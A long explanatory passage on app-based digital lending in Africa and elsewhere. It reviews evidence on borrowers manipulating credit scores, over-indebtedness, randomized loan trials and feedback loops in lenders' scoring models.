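In the simulated income rule from Nairobi, leaving out the habits that are easiest to change achieved most of what a strategy-robust rule could. In the theoretical model in *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024), when borrowers can see how much data a lender collects, they manipulate more as it uses more, so the lender may choose to use less data even if the extra data are free. Borrowers whom banks have never lent to have the most to lose when lenders use less data, since phone data may be the only way to tell which of them are reliable. The same group would lose from a ban on authorized users in the United States.

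A lender that refits its model every month may eventually stop rewarding a trick, although in theory retraining can also make the model swing back and forth. The lender first has to wait for loans to go bad, and it may never learn what the trick was. Matt Flannery, then head of Branch, told American Banker that the company's model was "kind of a black box, even to us".

Honest borrowers can be refused loans because of other people's manipulation, even when nobody has identified it. MyBucks set a target default rate of about 7% and had its software approve applicants accordingly. If manipulators raised the default rate among people with a certain kind of record, software like this would refuse more applicants, including honest people with the same record, who would not know why their chances had fallen.

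### From phone habits to pay and sales

Some African lenders now rely less on phone habits and more on income they can observe. Abuya argues in TechCabal that a shop's sales history and a worker's payroll data reveal more than how often someone charges a phone. Tala is moving towards partnerships and loans tied to existing commercial relationships. 4G Capital, which lends to small traders and kept its field staff while competitors automated, passed $1 billion in total lending across Kenya and Uganda in June 2026.

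Gaming doesn't seem to be the main reason for this. Abuya blames low and unpredictable incomes, which no model can fix, and says that better scoring can only "reduce fraud around the edges". But the change makes manipulation harder. A borrower can send a hundred texts in an evening, whereas faking a salary in payroll data would take an employer's help. A trader could still inflate her sales by paying herself through friends, but on a marketplace that charges commission she would lose money on every fake sale.

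M-KOPA, which sells smartphones on credit and can disable one remotely if the customer stops paying, now offers other loans based on customers' phone repayments. TechCabal's *Why M-KOPA is using smartphone repayments to expand digital lending* reports that the company has served nearly 10 million customers. A year of phone payments is difficult to fake, but borrowers have to take on one debt before they can qualify for another.

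The change would help some people whom earlier scores treated badly. A lender with payroll data would see that Belinda, the security guard who could not save with Equity Bank, was paid every month. Casual labourers and the vegetable seller who takes cash would be worse off.

A draft Kenyan consumer protection framework from March 2026 would make lenders assess and document each borrower's ability to repay, according to TechCabal's *Kenya will make small loans harder to justify* (2026). This may give lenders another good reason to prefer customers whose income is already recorded digitally, especially for loans as small as $10.

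### How common is manipulation?

These cases don't show how many people manipulate their scores. Lenders usually investigate when a loan goes bad, so they rarely examine anyone who gamed the score and then repaid. Suppose that 100 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers have manipulated their scores and 30 of them default. If the lender investigates one default in ten and detects every manipulation it investigates, it will find three cases. A second lender with 1,000 borrowers and only three manipulators will also find three if all of them default and are investigated, even though its true rate is 0.3% and the first lender's is 10%.

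Lenders that look for manipulation only among defaulted loans also overestimate how risky manipulators are. A lender that investigates more will find more cases even if borrowers' behavior has not changed.

Evidence from bad loans can also mislead. Avery and colleagues mention a 2007 study in which the ratings agency Fitch found authorized-user accounts on the files of people with high FICO scores who had defaulted on mortgages, and treated this as a sign of poor lending. But 35% of everyone scored in 2003 had such an account, and these people also tended to have better scores on their own accounts, so many would turn up among high-scoring defaulters even if nobody had ever rented an account. Showing that anything was wrong would require comparing the defaulters with high-scoring borrowers who repaid.

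Avery and colleagues didn't try to count renters, because the way bureaus store the data makes this "difficult if not impossible". Researchers on app lending have had to rely on a few examples. The 2020 version of the Nairobi paper said that manipulation of digital credit had "become commonplace", and the 2025 version says that lenders "increasingly face fraud" from it. Each version cites the Bloomberg story, one other source, and a survey in which people gave getting larger loans as a reason for saving. Björkegren and colleagues also found in 2020 that more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score", which is good evidence of interest but not of how many people succeed.

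Estimates are better for government benefits, where researchers could compare what people reported with and without a reason to change it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia by Camacho and Conover, who found that after local officials learned the eligibility formula, their manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

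A lender could similarly stop counting account activity for a randomly chosen group of customers, tell them so, and see how much their transfers fell compared with everyone else's. The Nairobi bank that capped the effect of account activity may already have the records to get a rough answer by comparing its customers' transfers before and after they noticed the cap.

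## Does app credit leave borrowers over-indebted?

People who learn how to raise their loan limits can borrow more, which helps them only if they can afford to repay. A person is over-indebted if they cannot repay their debt without serious sacrifice, such as going short of food, but each study measures this differently. Data from Kenya suggest that app borrowers often fall behind and that many cut back on food to repay. But researchers who compared people who got digital loans with similar people who didn't mostly found small benefits and no clear harm.

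### How many borrowers fall behind

Putman, Mazer and Blackmon (2021), in *Report on the Competition Authority of Kenya Digital Credit Market Inquiry*, combined a phone survey from September and October 2020 with lenders' records of loans from January 2019 to March 2020. Of the 793 people surveyed, 430 had taken a digital loan, and 77% of those borrowers said they had been unable to repay a loan at least once. Putman and colleagues take this to mean that these borrowers had paid late, and many of them probably repaid in the end.

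The lenders' records give a lower figure per loan. At one deposit-taking lender, which the report calls Provider F, 19.4% of loans were late, including 7.2% that defaulted, meaning they were still unpaid 90 days after the due date. But at some point, 67.7% of its borrowers had been late and 36.2% had defaulted.

These figures are compatible because people borrow repeatedly. If every loan had a 7.2% chance of default, someone who took six loans would have a 36% chance of defaulting at least once. Borrowers don't all carry the same risk, but the calculation shows how one loan in 14 can default when more than a third of a lender's customers have defaulted.

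Defaults also differ greatly in size. Provider F's defaulters owed an average of 5,272 shillings (roughly $50). Provider B, which made salary loans, had a default rate of only 1.5%, but its defaulters owed an average of 55,452 shillings (more than $500), and it recovered a smaller share of its money than Provider F did (92.7% versus 95.6%). Someone who owes ten times as much is probably in more trouble, but a default rate counts all defaulters equally.

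Putman and colleagues also asked about the sacrifices borrowers made to repay, which is closer to what over-indebtedness means. Most borrowers said they had cut spending on food to repay a mobile loan, and almost half had left another debt unpaid. On a strict reading, most had therefore been over-indebted at some time. But a "yes" could mean one cheaper meal or months of going without, and the survey took place during the pandemic, when 64% of respondents had less income than before.

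Credit bureau listings are a worse measure, because they depend on what lenders report. In April 2020, Kenya's central bank removed all negative listings for debts under 1,000 shillings and barred non-bank digital lenders from the credit information system. This reduced the number of people listed without reducing what anyone owed.

### Borrowing from several lenders

In the survey, 33% of borrowers said they had had more than one mobile loan open at the same time before 16 March 2020, when much of Kenya shut down. According to the report's summary, this rose to 44% after that date. But the main text says 44% of "these borrowers" "also" had overlapping loans during the pandemic. If "these borrowers" means those who had already reported overlapping loans, only about 15% of all borrowers had them during the pandemic. The earlier figure also covers all of a person's borrowing before the shutdown,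 while the later one covers only about six months. The survey therefore can't establish that overlapping loans became more common.

When asked why they had taken several loans, 52% of these borrowers mentioned emergencies and 35% said their loan limits were too small. Fewer reported rolling over debt, with 12% saying they took a second loan when they did not pay back the first and 7% saying they used the second loan to repay another mobile loan. The low starting limits that protect lenders from manipulation may also send honest borrowers to a second lender, who often can't see the first loan.

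Putman and colleagues matched borrowers across four lenders and found that only 6% had accounts with more than one. This is a lower bound, because the data did not include the two largest digital credit products. At one small lender, 65% of borrowers also had an account with at least one of the other three. MicroSave found that 62% of borrowers had more than one loan, also far above 6%, but the two studies covered different lenders and counted different things.

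About 82% of people with accounts at several lenders had taken a loan from one lender within 30 days of a loan from another. These loans did not always overlap. For example, a person who repaid the first lender on day 20 and borrowed from the second on day 25 would be included.

The default figures are mixed on whether overlapping loans are a sign of trouble. Among Provider F's customers who borrowed from several lenders in quick succession, 28.9% had defaulted on a loan from Provider F, compared with 36.2% of all its customers. The rate was 39.6% for those who borrowed quickly from other lenders but not from Provider F, and 25.5% for those who borrowed quickly from both.

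The rate in the last group is probably low because customers usually have to repay one loan before they can get the next. People who take many loans from Provider F in quick succession are therefore mostly people who have repaid their earlier ones. Some may have done so with money borrowed from another app, in which case no default would appear anywhere until they ran out of lenders.

### What a clean record earns

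Borrowers who repay early to raise their limit expect the lender to reward them. Putman and colleagues checked whether it does, using a random third of Provider F's accounts, which held more than five million loans. They compared each borrower's loans with one another, and allowed for the number of loans the person had taken, the total borrowed and a general price rise in mid-2019.

Borrowers who had paid late tended to get worse terms. For every 100 shillings of past penalties, the next loan was 116 shillings smaller, and its annual interest rate was about 0.65 percentage points higher. But borrowers who had never paid a penalty benefited little. They paid slightly less than average for their first few loans and more than average after their seventh. Overall, their loans were only 0.16 percentage points a year cheaper than average, and the typical Provider F customer paid interest of about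 73% a year.

Putman and colleagues suggest that the lender may treat many or frequent loans as a sign of risk, since late payment at Provider F became more common again around the tenth loan. If so, a customer who takes many loans to build a good record may be harming it. The estimates may also still include some of the price rise, though the researchers tried to remove it.

People got larger loans as they took out more of them, whether or not they had paid late. A borrower who repays early and then gets a bigger loan might therefore have got one anyway, which would help explain why people are so confident in tactics that nobody has tested.

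Repaying early can also be expensive. More than a third of the accounts in the inquiry held their loans for an average of less than four weeks, although nearly all lenders charged for at least a month. A 7.5% fee equals about 91% a year if the borrower keeps the money for 30 days, and about 391% if she repays after a week. Some lenders refund part of the fee. If hers doesn't, she pays the full fee for a week's use of the money and any benefit to her record from repaying early.

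Lenders don't always want the safest customers. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, studied Kutchova, a loan that the phone company Airtel offers through its mobile money network in Malawi. A scoring firm ranked potential customers by "predicted profitability". The researchers suspect this meant likelihood of repaying, but they point out that the most profitable customers were those who repaid late. Airtel collected 10% on a loan repaid on time and 32.5% on one repaid more than 15 days late. A model trained to predict profit could therefore favor people who pay late, as long as they eventually pay.

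### Does building a limit add to debt?

The inquiry can't identify loans that people took only to improve their record, but Provider F's data give a rough idea of what such loans might achieve. For every extra 1,000 shillings a person had borrowed in the past, the next loan was 44 shillings larger. To raise the next loan by 1,000 shillings this way, a borrower would need about 22,700 shillings of extra borrowing, which would cost about 1,700 shillings at M-Shwari's 7.5% fee.

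This estimate adjusts for the number of loans, so it leaves out any increase that comes from taking more loans rather than larger ones. It may also not be causal, because rising incomes may lead people both to borrow more and to get larger loans. On the other hand, the larger limit may last for many loans, which would spread the cost.

A borrower who leaves such a loan in her wallet and then repays it loses the fee but has no lasting debt. Her debt is more likely to grow once her limit rises, because people tend to use the higher limit. In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) tested this in Nigeria by randomly varying the size of a lender's first loan offer. For each extra dollar in that offer, people borrowed $1.24 more in total over about the next three months, because their later loans were also larger.

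### Borrowers and people who just missed out

Researchers can't tell from default counts whether borrowers would have been better off without the loans. They need to compare people who could borrow with people who couldn't but were otherwise as similar as possible.

M-Shwari gives each customer a credit score when they open an account, and people below a cut-off start with a credit limit of zero. In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019) used this cut-off to compare customers just above it with customers just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. They sampled 6,000 people who had opened accounts in early 2015 and surveyed them 18 months to two years later.

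The method depends on the score being opaque. If customers could learn the formula and raise their scores past the cutoff, those just above it would include the best informed and most determined applicants, and would no longer be comparable to those just below. M-Shwari never told customers their scores, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that customers just above and just below the cutoff looked similar.

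Of the people who qualified, 34% took out a loan. They borrowed about 480 shillings ($4.80) at a time and about $40 in total over 18 months. Among people just below the cut-off, 46% had a loan of any kind. People who qualified were 11 percentage points more likely to have one, and they did not borrow less elsewhere.

Nearly 90% of households had suffered a setback in the previous six months, such as an illness or a lost job. Among these, 68% of those just below the cut-off had gone without something they would normally have paid for, and those just above it were 6.3 percentage points less likely to. Those above it were also more likely to spend money on education, probably because a small loan let them pay for medicine without cutting school spending. Savings and assets did not change. Borrowers' interest came to about 1.2% of annual household spending, so there was little sign that the loans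 were a burden.

The 6.3-point reduction is surprisingly large for such small loans, since it is more than half of the 11-point increase in borrowing. M-Shwari may also have helped people who already had other loans, or the true effect may be smaller. The estimate has a standard error of 3.0 points, so it is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a reduction of about 12 points.

Brailovskaya and colleagues used the same method in Malawi. The loans were even smaller: two-thirds of eligible customers had a limit of about $1.40, and those who borrowed took a total of $5.70 over nine months. Among people just below the cut-off, 55% said they were satisfied with their finances, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those just above it. The researchers found no significant effect on debt or savings, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out fairly large ones. They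 write on VoxEU that, unlike the M-Shwari study, theirs found no effect on how people coped with setbacks.

This lack of measurable harm is surprising given the repayment record. Borrowers repaid only 38% of Kutchova loans in full and on time. They repaid another 47% in full but late, 4% in part, and 11% not at all. Surprisingly many borrowers missed the due date despite having enough money in their wallets to repay. Airtel then took the money automatically and added the late fee. But a 12.5% late fee on a loan of about a dollar is less than 20 cents. Airtel also told the researchers that it had never reported a defaulter to a credit bureau, so the main penalty was losing access to later Kutchova loans.

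### Teaching borrowers what a loan costs

In the same study, Brailovskaya and colleagues randomly chose some customers for a 15-minute recorded phone lesson on Kutchova's price, due date and late fees. It explained how the cost of borrowing adds up and warned that Airtel might report defaulters to a credit bureau. The lesson raised customers' knowledge of the terms by about a third of a standard deviation, but it also made them slightly more likely to take a loan (by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 40.6% in the control group). The researchers detected no improvement in repayment of individual loans, and because customers took more loans, the share who had ever defaulted rose by 1.6 points from 19.7%.

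One possible reason is that people had overestimated the cost of the loans. The lesson also understated the late fee. It used Airtel's published figure of 2.5%, and the researchers discovered only later, from the loan records, that Airtel was charging 12.5%. Because the lesson misled customers about the cost of paying late, it is hard to know what effect an accurate lesson would have had.

### Randomly approved loans in Nigeria

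The Nigerian lender approved half of the 46,937 people in the trial regardless of their credit scores, and the other half only if their scores were high enough. The loans cost 15% to 22% a month and had no late fee. Among people whose scores would normally have ruled them out, automatic approval raised total borrowing from the lender by about $30 over roughly three months.

It also raised their subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression. This is more than the average effect of cash transfer programmes that gave people far more money. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the timing of a loan may matter more than its size, which would fit their finding that larger first loans made no significant difference to well-being. People also borrowed less from friends and family, which may have spared them some embarrassment.

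The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending, savings or a 14-question index of financial health. They also found none on how people coped with setbacks, including when they measured this exactly as the M-Shwari study had. However, that last estimate had a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is compatible with an effect as large as the M-Shwari study found.

However, about 23% of the borrowers had defaulted at least once, and when the researchers called, people still owed 46% of the credit they had received. The survey therefore measured people's mood after they had received the money but before many of them had repaid it. Some of the improvement might have faded after they repaid.

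The researchers also invited all 46,937 participants to the survey by text message, but the analysis covers only 1,618 of them, or about 3%. Slightly fewer people responded in the automatically approved group. Someone who was behind on a loan might well ignore a text about the lender's app. The researchers weighted the responses to adjust for differences in response between groups and weeks, but this wouldn't correct the results if people in debt tended to avoid the survey.

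Even so, the trial is good evidence against the idea that small loans usually harm people with low credit scores. The Nigerian applicants also overestimated their future borrowing, predicting a 62% chance of borrowing again within 30 days when only 42% did. Researchers have found the opposite among American payday borrowers, who are overoptimistic and underestimate how much they will borrow.

### The study of Tala's customers

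The most positive results come from Kenya. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) studied a lender that had randomly approved some applicants its scoring model would have refused. *Digital loans push up borrowers’ social economic capital* (Amadala, 2025) identifies the lender as Tala. Lenders run such experiments to learn whether their models reject people who would repay.

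The researchers matched 5,023 of the randomly approved applicants with 4,352 refused applicants who had similar scores and had applied at about the same time, and compared how each group had changed by a later application, on average about five months afterwards. In that time, approved people took an average of 4.5 loans at an annual rate of about 200%. Compared with the refused group, they reported 20.8% higher monthly income and were 23.5% more likely to have work. They also travelled to 9.4% more cities and had 26.8% more text messages on their phones.

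The study's main problem is that it leaves out approved borrowers who defaulted. The lender collected most of this information when people applied for a loan, so the study covers only those who applied again, and borrowers who had defaulted couldn't. People who were refused had no loan to default on, so those who had similar bad luck could still apply again and stayed in the sample.

Leaving out defaulters could by itself make loans appear to improve employment when they have no effect. Suppose 1,000 approved and 1,000 refused applicants all have work at first, 200 in each group then lose it, and the loans don't affect anyone's job. If every borrower who loses work defaults and everyone else applies again, all of the remaining borrowers will have work, compared with 80% of the refused group. The approved group would seem 25% more likely to have work, about the size of the reported effect.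 Some people without work would repay, so the bias is probably smaller than this, but nobody can tell how much smaller without data on the defaulters.

Chen and colleagues tried to deal with the problem by using data the lender's app collected from phones whether or not their owners applied again. The results for transactions and travel were similar. But the app can't collect data from people who have deleted it, and defaulters have good reason to do so. Chen and colleagues also couldn't use the app data to check the effects on income and employment, which are the most important results.

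Borrowers may also manipulate the measures of financial health. Tala (2025) described the study as the first to show that phone data can measure financial health objectively. But many of the measures are the same kinds of data that lenders use for scoring, so borrowers have an incentive to change them. In the Nairobi experiment, texts were the easiest habit to change. People who have applied for several loans may also have learned to state a higher income. Such changes would not necessarily favour the approved group, because refused applicants have at least as much reason to try to look better the second time. Chen and colleagues note that the lender did not necessarily use these measures in its score, but borrowers do not know which ones it uses.

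The study also found greater improvements among people who had borrowed more in total, and cited this as evidence against overborrowing. That evidence is weak, because people could borrow more only if they had repaid their earlier loans.

### Slower loans and the promise of another one

Some over-indebtedness may depend on how lenders pay out and collect loans, as well as on who gets them. *Too Fast, Too Furious?* (Burlando, Kuhn and Prina, 2023) studied an online lender in Mexico that paid out approved loans in batches, two to four times a day. Applicants who just missed one batch had to wait for the next. They didn't know about the batches, so they couldn't time their applications around them.

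Missing a batch roughly doubled the waiting time, adding about ten hours. It also raised the share of loans repaid by 5.6 percentage points, which cut the default rate of 26.7% by about a fifth. The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 2.4 points, and it was not statistically significant for first-time borrowers alone. The researchers had to infer batch times from the records. They left out loans that arrived within 20 minutes after each inferred cut-off, because slow-to-process applications were overrepresented there, but their results changed little when they varied this window.

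Hardly anyone withdrew their application during the delay, so it didn't reduce default by removing the riskiest borrowers. The effect was concentrated among married people whose loans arrived a day later. Burlando and colleagues think the delay gave people time to reconsider a purchase or talk to their spouse. If they are right, some borrowers default because they spend the money impulsively, and a scoring model designed to identify risky people wouldn't detect this. In that case, a lender could also reduce default without changing anybody's limit.

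The promise of future credit can also improve repayment. Burlando and colleagues cite an earlier microfinance trial by Karlan and Zinman in which this incentive reduced the share of loans in collection by 2.5 percentage points, or 21%. This supports lenders' practice of raising limits for people who repay.

It seems to work less well on people who have already defaulted. In *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues ran a trial with an African digital lender on borrowers whose loans were 90 to 150 days overdue. All received weekly texts. One group learned that they could borrow again if they repaid, another got a plan to repay in four weekly instalments, a third got both, and a comparison group got ordinary reminders.

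The promise of future credit did not improve repayment on average, even though 59% of respondents had believed at the start that paying late would exclude them permanently. The notices about future credit may have made people feel more stressed and less financially secure, perhaps by reminding them of what they had lost. The repayment plan raised the share who paid anything from 16% to 25% and made people 41% more likely to clear the debt, which suggests that many defaulters wanted to repay but couldn't pay the whole sum at once.

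About 80% of borrowers who repaid in full took another loan from the same lender. In the group that got only a repayment plan, about one in five of these new loans went unpaid, though this was much better than the group's earlier repayment record.

### Why the counts look worse than the trials

The table sets out the four studies that estimate the effect of getting access to digital credit.

| Study | Comparison | Typical borrowing | Time until the follow-up | Main result |
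| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, Kenya | Just above and just below a score cut-off | $4.80 a loan | 18 months to two years | 6.3 points fewer households went without something after a setback |
| Brailovskaya and colleagues, Malawi | Just above and just below a score cut-off | $5.70 in total | About nine months | 12 points more people were satisfied with their finances |
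| Björkegren and colleagues, Nigeria | Random approval | $15 for the first loan | About three months | Well-being rose by 0.28 standard deviations |
| Chen and colleagues, Kenya | Random approval, then matching | $36 a loan | About five months | Stated income rose by 20.8% among people who applied again |

Most importantly, these studies have a comparison group, unlike the counts. In Putman and colleagues' survey, most borrowers had cut spending on food to repay a loan, but 68% of households just below M-Shwari's cut-off, which mostly lacked digital loans, had also gone without something after a setback. Many app borrowers are poor, have unstable incomes, and would have had to cut back even without the loans. The counts show that they are struggling, but not how much of this the loans caused.

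The trials report averages, which can hide serious harm to a minority. If 90% of Nigerian borrowers gained 0.4 standard deviations of well-being and the other 10% lost 0.8, the average gain would be 0.28, as in the trial, even though one borrower in ten would be much worse off. Björkegren and colleagues checked whether effects differed between groups. People with low scores or no job seemed to gain more, but these differences were mostly not statistically significant. The people most at risk may be those who keep borrowing from several lenders, and the researchers had no way to identify them in advance.

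The loans in the trials were also small. Kenya's licensed digital lenders had an average of about $125 outstanding per account in December 2025, more than eight times the average first loan in Nigeria and about 26 times the average M-Shwari loan in the cut-off study. Being unable to repay $5 is a small problem unless a credit bureau lists the borrower for it. Results from such loans are weak evidence about someone who has spent two years working up to a $300 limit.

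Both cut-off studies also measured effects on people near the line between approval and refusal. That group excludes a lender's long-standing customers, who have the highest limits and have had the most time to learn how the score works. The Tala study likewise covers only people the model would have refused. Neither type of study can show what happens to a good customer whose limit rises faster than her income.

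These studies also relied on lenders that were willing to share their records, and some of those lenders ran the random approvals themselves. Tala says it doesn't shame borrowers by contacting their families, and the Nigerian lender charged no late fees. Lenders that use abusive collection methods are less likely to share their records with researchers, and their borrowers probably do worse.

Finally, all four studies measured the effect of access to one lender, while the worry about overlapping loans concerns borrowing from a third or fourth. The Nigerian trial comes closest to testing the effect of larger debts, because the lender randomized the size of its first offer. People who got the largest offer borrowed about $39 more in total than those who got the smallest, and they were no worse off on any measure of welfare when the researchers called. But the calls came only about three months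 after they joined, when many still had to repay.

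## Feedback loops measured in credit markets

When an app lender approves a loan, raises a limit or reports a default, it adds to the records it will use to train its next model, so those records partly reflect its own earlier decisions. This feedback loop can run through four channels, and a lender that tracks just its overall default rate sees only their combined effect.

| Channel | How it changes the lender's data | What would show it | Evidence from app lending |
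| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation | A gamed feature predicts repayment less well | The feature loses predictive power where the lender rewards it, and keeps it where the lender doesn't | Inferred from an experiment without loans and from interviews |
| Improvement | People repay more often because a lender scores them | Borrowers who get a reason to improve, chosen at random, repay more than others | Partial |
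| Missing outcomes | The lender sees repayment only from people it approved | Random approval of people the model would refuse | Direct but thin |
| Effects of the decision | A price, limit, refusal or bureau record itself changes the chance of default | Near-identical borrowers who get different decisions repay at different rates | Direct, from one lender's records |

### Manipulation, and other reasons models fail

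American subprime mortgages are a well-known case of a credit model that failed because lenders responded to what it measured. Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, who could see only some facts about each borrower, so lenders had less reason to care about the rest, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied loans from 1997 to 2006 and found that as sales to investors rose, lenders favored borrowers who looked good on the reported facts, even when unreported facts suggested they were riskier. A model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 systematically underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 onward, and the errors were worst for borrowers whose unreported facts mattered most.

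In this case the lenders responded, and no borrower had to fake anything. The reported facts could all be true and still predict default less well, because borrowers with good credit scores no longer tended to have the same unreported qualities.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that this explains much of the failure. Using a database that has covered between 37% and 70% of the US mortgage market since 2004, they fitted models to loans from some years and predicted defaults in others. Both logistic regression and machine learning methods were often very inaccurate, including for loans made after 2008, when the private market for selling risky mortgages to investors had nearly disappeared. They attribute the errors to changes in the economy. For example, a small down payment is much riskier if house prices later fall. Training on a mix of good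 and bad years made the logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest.

A drop in accuracy is weak evidence of manipulation. The South American phone models in Björkegren and Grissen's study also became less accurate within months, before any customer knew that calls could be used for credit scoring. The mortgage study is more convincing than a before-and-after comparison because the errors were largest where its explanation implied they would be.

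The evidence of manipulation in app lending comes from the Nairobi experiment and from the bank that capped the effect of account activity. Neither measured how much worse a lender became at predicting repayment.

Carlson (2018), in *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*, considers manipulation "highly unlikely" at the African app lender whose records the study uses, because the score combined many features and applicants saw neither the features nor the score. Carlson also checked for signs that applicants were pushing their scores just past the lender's cutoff, and concluded that they weren't. This check would catch people who know where the cutoff is, but a borrower who moves money in circles just hoping for a better score could end up on either side of it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much borrowers have distorted the score.

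### Improvement

Many Kenyan borrowers take loans partly to build a record. In the United States, credit-builder loans are designed for this. The lender usually keeps the money in a locked account while the customer builds a payment history, and releases it once the loan is repaid.

Burke, Jamison and colleagues randomly encouraged some people to take out a credit-builder loan. On average, the loans had no effect on credit scores. They also caused some customers to fall behind on debts they already had, which suggests that many could not manage even a small extra monthly payment.

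People who took the loan saw their scores improve afterwards compared with people who didn't. Since the loan had no average effect, Burke and colleagues conclude that the people who chose it were already likely to improve. A model fitted to these records would learn that credit-builder customers are good risks, which would hold as long as the same kind of people kept signing up. If the model then gave higher scores for taking the loan, other people would take it to raise their scores, and the pattern would weaken. The same could happen if app borrowers took many small loans to raise their limits.

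Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, with more than 400,000 American student loan borrowers. They sent some of the borrowers messages saying that their FICO score was available to view, which reduced late payments and raised scores. The messages encouraged borrowers to make monthly payments they already owed, whereas a credit-builder loan added a new bill.

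### Outcomes the lender never sees

The "missing labels" problem becomes a feedback loop when a lender retrains its model, because the old model's refusals determine which repayment outcomes the new model can learn from.

Suppose a lender lends only to groups in which at least 85% of people repay. It makes 20 trial loans to casual labourers, 88% of whom would repay in the long run. About one time in five, 16 or fewer of the 20 (80%) will repay just by chance. The lender then stops lending to casual labourers and never collects the data that would correct its mistake, so the mistake can last indefinitely. If it instead thinks that a risky group is safe, it keeps lending, soon sees the defaults, and can correct the mistake by retraining its model.

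The cheapest remedy is to guess the missing outcomes, which the industry calls reject inference. Kozodoi (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, and a later paper, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), describe a careful way of doing this:

1. Filter the rejected applicants and draw a random sample of them.
2. Predict each one's outcome with a simple logistic regression fitted to approved borrowers.
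3. Keep only the most confident predictions, with more defaulters than repayers, since refused applicants are probably riskier.
4. Add these to the real data, repeat, and train a different kind of model on the result.

The logistic regression is deliberately simple. Methods based on decision trees can't extrapolate to applicants unlike any the lender has approved, and using two kinds of model reduces the risk that the final one will repeat the errors of the first. Kozodoi found that this procedure beat earlier ones on a real lender's data. But the labels are still guesses based on people the lender approved, so the method can't detect whether refused casual labourers repay for reasons that don't apply to approved customers.

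Tala and a Nigerian lender lent to some refused applicants at random, so both lenders can compare their models' predictions for these applicants with how many repaid. The published studies, though, mainly measured how borrowers fared.

Carlson reports limited evidence of this problem in app lending. Among first-time borrowers, default fell steadily as the score rose, but below a certain score it fell less steeply and less consistently. Carlson attributes this partly to the lender having approved few people with such low scores, which left the model with less data to learn from. However, borrowers below that score also got smaller loans, so the comparison doesn't separate how well the score predicts default from the effect of loan size.

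### How a limit changes repayment

Carlson also provides the best evidence that an app lender's decisions change the outcomes it is trying to predict. The study covers 85,000 borrowers and 340,000 loans from a lender active since 2015. First loans were $10 or less, and limits could rise to $500 for customers who repaid on time. Those who defaulted could never borrow from the lender again. The lender told customers that paying on time led to larger loans but kept the details secret.

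In late 2015 and early 2016, every new customer applied for $10. Those whose scores were above a threshold got it, while those below had to reapply for a smaller loan, usually $5. People just above and just below the threshold were otherwise very similar. Doubling the first loan raised default on it by 6 to 8 percentage points, from an average of 17.7%. The jump in default at the threshold disappeared when the lender later gave nearly everyone $10, and returned when the lender brought back the threshold rule.

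The score had placed slightly safer people above the threshold, but the lender's response to the score made them default more often. If the lender had refitted its model to these loans without allowing for their size, customers just above the threshold would have appeared riskier than those just below it. The loop runs the other way in the biased-coin example from performative prediction, where predictions make themselves come true.

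The result for second loans was very different. The lender normally raised a customer's limit only if she had made a certain share of her payments on time. It lowered this requirement by 25 percentage points in November 2015 and again in March 2016, each time for about a month and without telling anyone. This let some customers borrow $20 when they would otherwise have been limited to a second $10 loan. Carlson compared them with customers who always qualified for $20, to account for changes that affected everyone.

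Doubling the size of the second loan cut its default rate by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of 5.0%. Carlson argues that customers who saw their limit rise expected it to keep rising, which gave them more reason to repay. But these customers also became 8.6 percentage points more likely to default eventually, from an average of 50.9%, as more of them moved up to larger loans and then defaulted on those.

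The borrower's behavior therefore falls somewhere between improvement and manipulation. She became more likely to repay her current loan, so a model that predicts repayment loan by loan would show an improvement, while one that predicts whether a customer will ever default would show a deterioration. A lender that judged the looser rule by its effect on the next loan would have considered it a success.

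It isn't clear how many of these customers planned to default. Carlson notes that 76% of defaulted loans had no repayments, which suggests that people decided to keep the money. But Burlando and colleagues, whose repayment plans got more defaulters to pay, think that many had suffered temporary shocks. Someone whose limit has outgrown her income may also pay nothing because she can't pay the whole sum. Either way, a series of small, punctual repayments was a weaker predictor of whether a customer would repay the next, larger loan than it seemed.

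Many Kenyans believe that repaying early and reborrowing immediately will raise their limit. Half of all new loans were taken out on the day the borrower repaid the previous one, and the typical repaid loan was paid off two weeks early. Of the customers who took their next loan within a day on average, 72% eventually defaulted, compared with 34% of those who waited longer. These figures don't show that the habit causes default, since people who are short of money also reborrow at once.

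The borrowers in Carlson's study were unusually well off. More than half had a degree, and their average reported income was about $420 a month, so a larger first loan could be an even heavier burden for poorer customers.

### Records that follow borrowers to other lenders

One lender's decision can also change how other lenders see the borrower. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2021), in *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, studied a British lender whose loans averaged £288 at annual rates above 700%. An earlier draft, *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (2017), describes the design in more detail. The lender assigned 51,355 first-time applicants to loan officers essentially at random within each branch, allowing for nationality and the week of application. Some officers approved more people than others, so two similar applicants could get different decisions depending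 on which officer they saw.

According to the draft, taking the loan lowered an applicant's credit score by 4.7% within the same quarter and by 10% after a year. The immediate fall happened because people who take such loans are riskier on average, so the bureau's formula treats the loan itself as a warning sign. Missed payments didn't cause it. If anything, fewer debt collectors were checking these borrowers' files.

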